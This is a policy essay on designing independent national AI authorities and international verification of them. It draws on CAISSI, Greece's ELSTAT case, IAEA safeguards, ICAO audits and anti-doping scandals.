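UK AISI was developed within Britain's technology department, which seeks investment from the labs and signed the 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. It has strong technical staff and good access to unreleased models, but no statute of its own. Britain has few frontier labs to protect apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. UK AISI might therefore be more credible when testing other countries' models as an outsider than when writing Britain's own declarations.

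China's Cyberspace Administration is closest to the security agency in the table, although its main concern is what people can read and say online. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, so it answers to the political leadership. The ministry for industry and the state planning agency do more to promote AI. China therefore separates regulator from promoter more clearly than the Commerce Department does, but both report to the same leaders, who have made success in AI a national goal. A Chinese network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2025, has useful expertise, but several of its members also develop models or belong to ministries that promote them.

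None of these bodies would be a good national authority as it stands. The most promising arrangement is probably an independent commission that signs the declarations and receives raw data from both labs and testers. CAISSI or UK AISI could keep testing from inside a ministry, where labs are used to working with it, as long as the ministry could not edit the results before the commission received them. The commission would need some engineers of its own, who would hold security clearances and be barred from returning to the ministries that promote or buy AI. This would be easier to arrange before the authority exists, because Japan and the United States both had to staff their new regulators from the old ones.

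## Protecting the authority's leaders, budget and right to publish

An independent commission that signs a country's AI declarations still needs a head, a budget and permission to publish. Even a government that has promised not to interfere can use any of these to pressure the commission. The usual protection is a set of clauses in the commission's founding law. Each clause blocks one kind of pressure, but most can be bypassed in a well-known way.

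### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI had few of these protections. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, by administrative decision and without its own statute. Under President Biden, the leading labs voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

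ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as its acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

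CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At a rough guess of $400,000 a year per engineer, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for 25 people. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million and let the centre advise senior officials directly. That would roughly match the British budget, but more money would not have kept the centre's first director in the job.

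Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings "in deference to the tech industry". Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. This is a reasonable argument for a body that advises its own government, since its advice is of little use if it never reaches the president. But a national authority also has to convince other governments, and closeness to the president would give them no reason to trust its reports more.

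Ending publication probably did more damage than the reporting line. The centre's best-known report under its previous name, from September 2025, found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and Washington lost nothing by publishing it. Outsiders also needed to see how the centre would handle a bad result for an American lab, which they can't do now that it no longer publishes.

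| Safeguard | Pressure it blocks | Common way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by more than one body | A minister picks a loyal head | Leave the post to an acting head |
| Fixed term | A new government replaces the head | Abolish the office |
| Dismissal only for cause | A minister fires the head over a finding | Find a cause |
| Multi-year or fee-based funding | A ministry cuts the budget as punishment | Change the formula |
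| Competitive pay | Staff depend on the labs' expertise | Freeze hiring |
| Limits on moving to and from labs | Staff go easy on a future employer | Grant waivers |
| Bar on ministerial instructions | A minister orders a change | Make a phone call |
| Duty to publish | Officials bury a finding | Delay, classify or stop testing |

### Hiring and firing the head

A minister who alone chooses the authority's head can pick someone compliant and may never need to interfere later. Requiring approval from a second body, such as a parliamentary committee, would allow that body to reject such a candidate. But the government could avoid this check by nominating no one and leaving an acting head in charge, who may want to please the minister to get the permanent job. The law could end any acting appointment after 90 days and then give the post to a deputy whom the minister and the second body had already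 approved.

The head's fixed term should be longer than the gap between elections, and the head should not be able to serve a second one, because someone who wants reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. The term also needs a rule on dismissal. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, had a four-year term that began in January 2024. On August 1, 2025, the bureau cut its estimate of job growth in May and June by 258,000. President Trump ordered her dismissal the same day and alleged, without evidence, that the figures were rigged.

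At the start of 2012, Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term more than two years early by replacing the commissioner's office with a new agency. The European Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, about five months before the term would have expired. A treaty on AI could treat abolishing an authority as dismissing its head, and require the old head to lead the new body until the term ran out.

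Rules that allow dismissal only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, depend on who decides whether there is cause. In August 2025 Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let the dismissal take effect while the case continued. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the majority thought the government's arguments would in effect turn the protection "into at-will employment".

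In Cyprus, judges decide whether to remove the chief auditor. In September 2024, eight judges issued a 209-page ruling removing Odysseas Michaelides from the post for misconduct. *The Greek Herald*'s "Cyprus Supreme Court removes Comptroller General Odysseas Michaelides for misconduct" places the case within a longer dispute between Michaelides and the attorney general, so the hearing did not dispel every suspicion about the motive. But it produced a reasoned judgment, which would give a foreign government much more to assess than a minister's dismissal letter.

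### Money, pay and jobs at the labs

A ministry that sets an authority's budget every year can punish it for an unwelcome finding without mentioning the finding. Multi-year funding makes this harder, and a formula written into law makes it harder still, although a legislature can rewrite the formula. In 2010 Congress let the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12% of the Reserve's operating expenses, but in 2025 Congress cut the limit to 6.5%.

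Industry fees free an authority from relying on the ministry for money but can make it dependent on the companies it regulates. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue. The office was lenient with Washington Mutual for years before the bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

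An AI authority would have even fewer payers. If one lab paid 40% of the fees and a finding forced it to stop training new models, the authority could lose 40% of its income. It would be better for the tax office to collect a levy on computing capacity and pass the money to the authority regardless of its findings. The authority would also need a reserve, perhaps a year's spending, in case a large lab closed or moved abroad.

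The authority must pay enough to hire inspectors who understand training runs, because otherwise they have to ask the lab to explain them. The ordinary US civil service scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and experienced AI researchers can earn several times that in industry. Congress already lets some financial regulators pay above the scale. Higher salaries won't help much if the finance ministry can freeze hiring, so the statute should protect the number of posts as well as the salaries.

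Restrictions on later employment are expensive for staff when labs pay far more than the authority. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year at the authority and a lab offers $800,000. A two-year ban on joining the lab would cost the engineer $1.6 million in lab pay, and many good candidates would never apply to the authority. The authority could reduce that loss by a quarter by paying the old salary during the ban. It could also use a narrower rule that lets former staff join a lab but bars them from working on any case they handled and from contacting their old colleagues about the lab's business.

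People who join the authority from a lab often still own shares in that lab, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Keeping them away from cases about their former employer solves only part of the problem, because a finding against a competitor could also raise the value of their shares. An independent trustee should take over the shares on the first day and sell them as soon as the lab's rules allow. Until the shares are sold, the owner should not work on frontier labs at all.

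### Instructions and publication

A statutory bar on ministerial instructions stops a minister from ordering the authority to change a figure, but few ministers would put such an order in writing. An adviser can still ask to see a report early, or mention that its timing is awkward, without breaking the statute.

In 2012, the European Court of Justice held that Austria's data protection commission lacked the complete independence EU law required. Austrian law freed the commission from instructions, but a federal official supervised by a superior ran its daily business, its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to be told about its work. The court did not need proof that anyone had influenced a decision. CAISI's reported line to the White House would easily fail such a test.

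An AI authority can't avoid all contact with ministers, because they need to know quickly about a dangerous model. If the law requires the authority to keep minutes of every contact for the verifier, a minister could still phone a commissioner at home to ask for a favour, but would also be asking the commissioner to break the law by leaving the call out of the minutes.

The duty to publish needs deadlines. Statistical offices announce months ahead when they will release unemployment figures, so people notice if the figures don't appear. CAISSI had no such timetable, and nobody outside can say which of its reports are late or whether they exist. The law could require a summary of each completed test within, say, 60 days, and a public list of every test the authority has begun. If officials withhold a report to protect secrets, the list should still give its date, the lab's name and the legal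 ground for withholding it. If the authority started avoiding bad news by doing fewer tests, the public would see fewer new entries on the list.

### The prosecution of Greece's chief statistician

Greece gave its statistics office most of these protections in 2010, but the office's head still spent about 15 years fighting criminal cases over figures that European authorities accepted.

In early October 2009, the Greek government told Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to expect a budget deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year. Later that month, after an election, a new government raised the estimate to 12.5%. Eurostat published a figure of 13.6% in April 2010 but expressed reservations about the quality of the data. The figure reached 15.4% in November 2010, and later revisions changed it by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

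The European Commission reported in January 2010 that Greek officials had deliberately misreported data. Greece's parliament replaced the statistics office, which was part of the finance ministry, with an independent authority called ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became its president that August for a five-year term.

Much of the last increase came from ELSTAT adding a number of loss-making public enterprises that earlier figures had left out of the government's accounts, as EU rules required. Similarly, a lab that leaves out reinforcement learning when it reports a training run gets a low total.

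Georgiou's revision accounted for 1.8 of the 11.7 percentage points by which the deficit rose. In May 2010, three months before he arrived, Greece had agreed to its first rescue loan and the austerity that came with it. His accusers nevertheless claimed that he had inflated the deficit and pushed the country deeper into austerity. Prosecutors opened an investigation in September 2011 and brought charges in 2013, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*. Several investigating judges and prosecutors proposed dropping the charges, without success.

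There were three main sets of proceedings:

- **The deficit figures.** Judges cleared Georgiou of falsifying them, but higher courts twice annulled the decision. A third panel cleared him in 2019.
- **Slander.** A former official sued over Georgiou's criticism of the old statistics. A civil court found him liable in 2017 for "simple slander", which in Greek law covers true statements that damage a reputation. The Supreme Court annulled an appeal ruling against him in May 2023, Amstat News (2023) reported. In a parallel criminal case, a one-year sentence fell on technical grounds, and the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) explains that it was then too late for a new trial.
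- **Breach of duty.** A court acquitted him in 2016. An appeals court tried him again in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2018.

The breach-of-duty case matters most for anyone drafting a statute. Georgiou's offence was sending the November 2010 figures to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. Xafa (2025) points out in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that the European code of practice gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for publishing data, because figures are not a matter for a vote, but the Greek courts read the rules differently.

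In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial. Among other failings, the Greek courts had not properly dealt with a request to ask the EU's own court what the code meant. The Greek government contested the ruling, then gave up. Georgiou applied for the case to be reopened, backed by statisticians' organisations including the International Statistical Institute (ISI (2025)). Before the hearing, the American Statistical Association called on the court to end what it described as 14 years of legal persecution. At the hearing, in September 2025, a deputy prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction. The Supreme Court annulled it a year later, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) and Bankingnews' *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα*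 (2026) reported on September 14.

Xafa, who once sat on the IMF's board, thinks politicians in both main parties wanted a scapegoat so they could blame the lenders for austerity. Xafa is plainly on Georgiou's side, but the evidence alone doesn't easily explain why acquittals were repeatedly annulled. Governments answered appeals for support by saying they could not comment on court cases.

The safeguards partly worked. Georgiou served his full term, the figures stood, and Xafa notes that ELSTAT still uses the method. Greece's creditors were demanding accurate numbers at the time, which must have helped. But the rule against dismissal did not protect him from prosecutors, and any official who followed the case will have learned that publishing a correct figure can lead to prosecution.

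An AI authority's statute should therefore state who makes the final decision on a declaration. If a commission decides, its members should agree on the method before they see the result and should not be able to reject a figure because they dislike it. The statute should also protect members and staff from prosecution and lawsuits over work they did in good faith, and provide for their legal costs, even after they leave. Immunity could protect a dishonest head, so it should not cover bribes or figures the head knew were false.

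### Does formal independence lead to actual independence?

Political scientists have tried to measure how much difference such laws make. Fabrizio Gilardi devised the best-known index of formal independence in the early 2000s. It covers rules on the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each of these five groups gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agency's overall score is the average.

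An average can hide a serious weakness. An authority with full marks in four groups and zero for finances and organisation would score 0.8, even though a ministry could leave it without staff. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop later used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each rule indicates independence, which improves on weighting every group equally. For a single authority, the lowest group score is still a safer guide than the total, because a government needs only one effective means of pressure.

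In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Hanretty and Koop compared the formal independence of Western European regulators with a proxy for their actual independence, built from data on chief executive appointments. Agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. The rule of law and the number of "veto players", the parties and institutions that must agree before a policy can change, also mattered.

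In 2007, Martino Maggetti had reached a less encouraging result from a close study of 16 Western European agencies, finding that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The two findings are compatible because legal protection can make independence in practice more likely across a large group of agencies and still fail to secure it in a particular one, as the Greek case suggests.

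In 2016, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied over 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the agency was formally more independent. Governments apparently take more care to appoint an ally when they can't give orders later. For an AI authority, the rule for appointing leaders is therefore at least as important as the protection they receive once in office.

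Older research on central banks suggests a simple way to check an authority's independence, which is to look at how often its leader changes. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries in 1992 and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governors lost their jobs was a better guide. Cukierman saw a warning sign in more than about one change every four or five years, because the governor would then rarely outlast a government. CAISSI lost two directors in 2026, eight to ten times that rate.

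This research mostly measures who gets the top job and how long they keep it, which are easier to observe than suppressed findings. None of it estimates how much more honest reports become when a law gives the leader a fixed term.

### What US law now allows

Since June 29, 2026, Congress probably can't promise that the head of a US AI authority with real powers over the labs could be fired only for serious misconduct. A foreign government might want that promise from the United States.

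In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump did not accuse them of any of these. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld that law in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

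Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and Roberts counted all three as exercises of executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would be one of them.

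The argument for the ruling is that voters can hold a president accountable for an agency's mistakes only if the president controls the agency. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Slaughter telling NPR that independence lets commissions decide "on the merits, about the facts". The accountability argument is weak for an international declaration, because its foreign readers can't vote in American elections.

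The Federal Reserve remains an exception. The court decided Lisa Cook's case, *Trump v. Cook*, five to four on the same day, though Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that the justices did not settle whether there was good cause to dismiss her. An AI authority could hardly use this exception, because it rests on the Fed's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic.

Congress may have more freedom with a body that only gathers facts. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier case that distinguished law enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The obvious model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her.

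Such an office could examine the declarations and tell Congress if they were wrong. Its legal position would be much weaker if it forced entry to a data centre or fined a lab, since Roberts wrote that carrying out a law against private parties is executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Signing a declaration to other states would probably also be up to the president, as part of foreign policy. The United States could therefore have an executive authority that inspects labs and signs declarations, led by people the president can fire, and a protected auditor in Congress that checks the authority's files.

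Congress can also regulate how the executive authority works. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes, which would give minority-party members some influence, but warns that they could slow or stop an agency's work. That would be a bad result for an authority whose main temptation is not to publish. Its reports should instead go out on their due dates unless four of the five commissioners vote to withhold them. If the threshold stays at four even when seats are vacant, a president who fires two commissioners leaves too few to withhold a report.

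This would not stop a president from classifying the report or replacing the commissioners with more cooperative ones. A treaty could not restore the old protection either, because the Supreme Court has held since 1957 that treaties cannot override the Constitution. Other governments negotiating with Washington would do better to ask for the publication rule, the congressional auditor, and immediate notice of any commissioner's departure and the reasons for it.

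## How an international verifier can check the authority itself

Fixed terms, separate budgets and a duty to publish make it harder for ministers to interfere with a national authority, but other governments can't see from abroad whether these protections work. An international verifier could find out more by reading the authority's files, talking to its staff and repeating some of its inspections. These checks cost money and irritate the host government, so the verifier first has to decide how far to rely on the authority.

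### Should the verifier trust the authority or test it?

A national authority belongs to the state it reports on, however good its statute, and some people conclude that an international verifier should never rely on the authority's reports for anything the verifier could check itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes furthest. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China and assumes that the two will hardly trust each other. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and intelligence agencies would help find hidden ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is less strict and accepts AI developers' reports on their own systems as a possible first step, but not as a replacement for outside checks.

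Checking everything directly would be expensive. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to universities and medium-sized companies as well as frontier labs.

Even a much narrower agreement would need a lot of inspectors. Suppose, as an invented example, that it covers 40 large data centres, and that five inspectors spend three days at each of them four times a year. The verifier would need 2,400 inspector-days a year to make all these visits itself. If the national authorities made them and the verifier repeated one in eight, it would need only 300. Adding 200 days to audit the authorities themselves would bring its total to 500, almost 80% fewer.

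A credible authority also means fewer foreign inspectors inside the labs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international body examines another state's activities itself, from indirect verification through a domestic regulator. They expect the inspecting side to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, and the inspected side to prefer indirect verification because it protects secrets. Secrecy is a serious concern because inspectors will remember what they saw on a screen even if they wipe the computer's memory before leaving the lab.

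The verifier has a strong case for relying on the authority only if the authority's inspections are honest, and it can't know that without repeating some of them. So the two views differ mainly on how much testing is enough and whether a good record should reduce it. Nuclear inspectors have worked with one answer since the 1970s.

### What the nuclear rules say about national systems

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the IAEA. The terms come from *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), a model text usually called INFCIRC/153, which a committee worked out in 1970. According to an IAEA account, the basic idea was that a national organisation in each country would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for the international checks.

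Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run a system of accounting for its nuclear material. The IAEA must be able to verify the system's findings, and its work must include "independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency", such as weighing some of the material. Under the same paragraph, the IAEA must take account of how well the state's system works. Paragraph 31 requires it to make full use of that system and avoid needless duplication.

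The text allows inspectors to read the records, watch plant staff take samples and keep duplicates, check the calibration of instruments, and use their own equipment. If the state has agreed, they may also apply seals that show tampering. State officials can accompany inspectors but must not delay them. The IAEA normally gives between 24 hours' and a week's notice, but paragraph 84 lets it carry out some routine inspections unannounced, chosen at random.

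INFCIRC/153 also limits how many days inspectors may spend at a site. For a reactor, the yearly maximum for routine inspections is a sixth of a "man-year", which the text counts as 300 days, so 50 days. For large plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the maximum is

D = 30 × √E

where D is the number of inspector-days and E the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 days of inspection, and one with 1,600 could receive 1,200. Four times the material therefore allows only twice the inspection.

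Paragraph 81 lists the criteria for setting the actual number of inspection days below that maximum. One is the quality of the state's accounting system, including "the extent to which the operators of facilities are functionally independent" of it. Others are how promptly the state reports and whether its figures agree with the IAEA's own. A country can therefore expect more inspection days if its nuclear accountants work for the plants, and can reduce the number by making the accountants independent.

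An AI agreement could use the same method by setting a maximum for each data centre according to its computing capacity, then letting the authority's record determine how much of that maximum the verifier uses. But on independence, paragraph 81 mentions only the operators. An AI version should also have the verifier check whether the authority is independent of the ministries that fund the labs or buy their models, because sponsor conflicts start with those ministries.

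The United States and China are not used to such rules. The IAEA wrote INFCIRC/153 for states without nuclear weapons. The two countries accept inspections only under voluntary agreements, in which they list civil sites and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Neither has ever had to open its whole nuclear industry to foreign inspectors.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state laboratory, had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had produced only about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average, but some of it had reached 77%. *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, in Arms Control Today, cites a diplomatic source who said that level was theoretically high enough for a weapon. KAERI scientists had also separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. South Korea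 had reported neither experiment, although its agreement with the IAEA required it to.

The IAEA's report to its board shows that South Korea's national nuclear accounting system had sent the agency incomplete or false information for more than 20 years (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*, IAEA, 2004).

| Date | What South Korea told the IAEA | What had happened |
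|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | A small fuel assembly was still in a research reactor | Scientists took it apart and dissolved it that April and May |
| September 1983 | The assembly was unused when they discarded it | It had spent 82 days in the running reactor |
| December 1999 | It did not acknowledge separating any plutonium | Scientists had done so in 1982 |
| March 2004 | The laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material | Scientists had enriched uranium in 2000 |

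Inspectors found the plutonium by taking swabs. In November 1997, samples from shielded rooms next to the reactor contained two particles that didn't match anything South Korea had declared. The technique was fairly new, so the IAEA treated the result with caution and waited two years to raise the matter. A second set of samples confirmed the finding only in October 2003. South Korea explained the particles the following March, more than six years after the first result.

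The IAEA had less success with the lasers. It asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, but South Korea refused both times. An additional protocol giving inspectors wider access came into force in February 2004. Inspectors entered the centre in March, but South Korea did not let them take samples until it had submitted a new declaration. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) argues that KAERI confessed to its ministry that June because it expected sampling to expose the experiments. If so, the authority learned what the state laboratory had done because foreign inspectors were about to find out.

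The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. Kang and colleagues accepted this and thought it suggested very poor regulation. The diplomatic source in Vienna was more sceptical, pointing out that the work took place in a government laboratory. Either way, the verifier had received false reports, so it should test an authority's ability to find violations as well as its willingness to report them.

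#### The safeguards office inside the institute

The ministry of science was formally responsible for nuclear accounting. In the 1990s the government set up a technical centre inside KAERI to help with safeguards. So when KAERI's scientists enriched uranium in 2000, experts who helped the state check the institute also worked there. The centre may not have known about the experiments. But an engineer there who noticed a missing batch of uranium would have had to raise it with an employer whose president, according to South Korea, had authorised the work.

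South Korea moved the centre out of KAERI in 2004 and attached it to the institute for nuclear safety. In June 2006 the centre became a separate body, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), according to the IAEA's *Republic of Korea*. In 2008 the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion", meaning it had found no sign of diverted material or undeclared nuclear activities in the country. A more flexible inspection system, which usually involves fewer routine visits, began that July, according to a KINAC presentation.

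KINAC still worked for the science ministry at the time. That ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear energy until South Korea created an independent commission, the NSSC, in 2011, according to the commission. The IAEA therefore began to relax its routine checks three years before the government separated the two functions. The IAEA seems to have relied mostly on its own samples and access, which was reasonable, though paragraph 81 would also have allowed it to give credit for moving the centre out of KAERI.

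#### Why matching records were not enough

South Korea also had to account for about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal that it had made in the 1980s. Its records matched its declaration, but it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994, and the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had produced. In another case, samples that supposedly came from a former coal mine contained depleted uranium, which is a by-product of enrichment and is not mined.

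Nuclear work can leave detectable particles on a wall for 15 years, but a training run leaves no such trace, and a lab can delete its logs in an afternoon. An AI verifier would therefore have to secure the records during the run or soon afterwards.

### How aviation auditors grade national authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, mostly leaves the oversight of airlines to national regulators and audits those regulators. Its compulsory audits began in 1999, after years in which some states had signed safety standards without enforcing them. Harack and colleagues mention civil aviation as a precedent for an AI regime in which an international body judges whether each country has put common standards into its law.

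Auditors work through several hundred standard questions in eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. They ask, for example, whether the law lets inspectors board an aircraft and see its documents, whether the authority can recruit and keep qualified staff, and whether a state that both regulates and provides a service keeps the two jobs separate. A manual on how to follow up a safety defect is useful, but auditors also ask for evidence that someone has done it, such as the file on a particular defect.

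ICAO turns the answers into a score called "effective implementation":

EI = S ÷ A × 100

where S is the number of satisfactory answers and A the number of questions that apply to the country. A state with 600 satisfactory answers out of 800 scores 75%. Every question counts the same, so a country could lose as many points for a missing guidance document as for failing to inspect its largest airline. ICAO reduces this problem by publishing separate scores for each area and for eight "critical elements" of oversight, from basic legislation to the correction of safety problems.

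A state with poor audit results has to submit a plan to correct the problems. If auditors find an immediate danger, such as a regulator that lets unqualified airlines keep flying, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". The state gets a short time to fix the danger before ICAO publishes the warning.

Such a warning was expensive for Thailand in 2015. Auditors found that the Thai regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers that spring, ICAO published its warning in June, and the United States lowered its own rating of Thailand in December. The Thai government split its aviation department, which had also run airports, into a regulator and an airport operator. The new regulator checked the airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

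ICAO can't fine a country or ground its aircraft. Thailand acted because other governments cared about the audit and could keep Thai airlines out of profitable markets. An AI verifier would also need members willing to restrict access to their markets, perhaps by requiring extra tests before admitting models from a country whose authority has failed its audit.

A good score can also be falsely reassuring. The United States scored about 91% after an audit in 2007. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated too much of its safety work to Boeing employees. The score may have been accurate when ICAO awarded it, since the audit was 11 years old by the first crash and covered far more than the approval of new aircraft. But the auditors could more easily check whether a system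 for delegating work existed than whether a Boeing engineer would report bad news through it.

### Russia's doping scheme

International sport relies on national authorities for much of its drug testing. A country's anti-doping agency collects urine and blood samples from athletes, sends them to a laboratory and decides most of the resulting cases. A government that wants medals therefore has much the same conflict of interest as one that wants its AI lab to succeed. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories, monitors the national agencies and can appeal against their decisions. Governments pay half of WADA's budget and the Olympic movement pays the rest.

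In Russia, the anti-doping laboratory and the national anti-doping agency worked for the state. When a sample tested positive, the Moscow laboratory told the sports ministry, where a deputy minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If the answer was "save", the laboratory reported the sample as clean. The law professor Richard McLaren, who investigated for WADA, concluded in December 2016 that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved in the scheme or benefited from it. The national agency also helped, for example by warning athletes before supposedly unannounced tests.

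During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the laboratory had foreign experts and observers in the building, so it could not just enter a false result. At night, staff passed bottles of urine through a hole in the wall to a room that the security service controlled. Officers there had worked out how to open the tamper-proof caps, and they replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had provided months before. The staff then added salt or water to match the original measurements.

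A team of international observers praised the testing at Sochi, much as the IAEA's 2007 reviewers had praised Japan's nuclear regulator. Insiders exposed the fraud. Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of the Russian agency, had been writing to WADA since 2010, but WADA said it lacked the power to investigate. He and his wife Yuliya, a runner, took their evidence to German television, which broadcast it in December 2014. That month the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, destroyed 1,417 samples before a visit by WADA. He later fled to the United States and described the bottle-swapping to the *New York Times* in 2016.

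McLaren could then check Rodchenkov's account against the sample bottles. Experts found scratches inside the caps, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce. Two samples from women ice hockey players contained male DNA. These findings were good evidence that the scheme existed, but not always that a particular athlete had taken part. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russians of doping at Sochi because it found the evidence against them insufficient.

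#### The altered laboratory data

WADA suspended Russia's anti-doping agency in 2015 and reinstated it in September 2018, on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. A WADA team copied the data in January 2019. A whistleblower had given WADA an older copy of the laboratory's database in 2017, so its investigators could compare the two.

They found that hundreds of suspicious results had disappeared. People had also deleted or altered the underlying files, set back computer clocks to make some of the changes look older, and planted messages that seemed to show Rodchenkov extorting money from athletes. Some of the changes dated from December 2018 and January 2019, after Russia had promised to hand over the data and when WADA's team was about to arrive or already there.

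WADA imposed four years of sanctions in December 2019. A year later, the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that the data had been manipulated but cut the sanctions to two years. Yuri Ganus, who had taken over the Russian agency in 2017 and publicly criticised the manipulation, lost his job in August 2020. The organisations that dismissed him cited financial irregularities, which he denied.

The case of Ganus suggests that an authority does not simply reflect its state. He told the truth about his own government's data, but apparently could not prevent the changes to it. A verifier should therefore try to find out who falsified a declaration before it punishes the authority.

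### The 23 Chinese swimmers

The World Anti-Doping Code that took effect in January 2021 requires national agencies to be "independent in their operational decisions and activities from sport and government". Anyone who helps run a sports federation, an Olympic committee or the government department responsible for sport must stay out of those decisions. Governments don't sign the code, so it says only that they should respect this autonomy. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, is attached to the government's sports administration, which also oversees the national teams.

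Just as that version of the code took effect, 23 leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a prescription heart drug, at a competition in Shijiazhuang. CHINADA didn't suspend them. More than two months later, investigators from the Ministry of Public Security reported traces of the drug in the kitchen of the hotel where the swimmers had stayed. CHINADA concluded in June that they had eaten contaminated food and had not broken the rules. WADA reviewed the file and decided not to appeal. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, when the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD reported them.

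WADA has a serious defence of its decision not to appeal. The drug concentrations were very low. The swimmers came from different clubs, and some who took several tests alternated between positive and negative results, which doesn't fit deliberate doping. WADA obtained unpublished data from the drug's manufacturer, and outside lawyers advised that an appeal would probably fail. Pandemic restrictions prevented a visit to China. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to examine its conduct, found in 2024 that WADA had not favoured China and that its decision was reasonable.

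Critics, led by Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, reply that the rules required CHINADA to suspend the swimmers provisionally as soon as it knew the results, and to make the cases public. Nobody has explained how a prescription drug got into the kitchen. Tygart's questions are fair, though he is hardly neutral, since American swimmers compete with Chinese ones.

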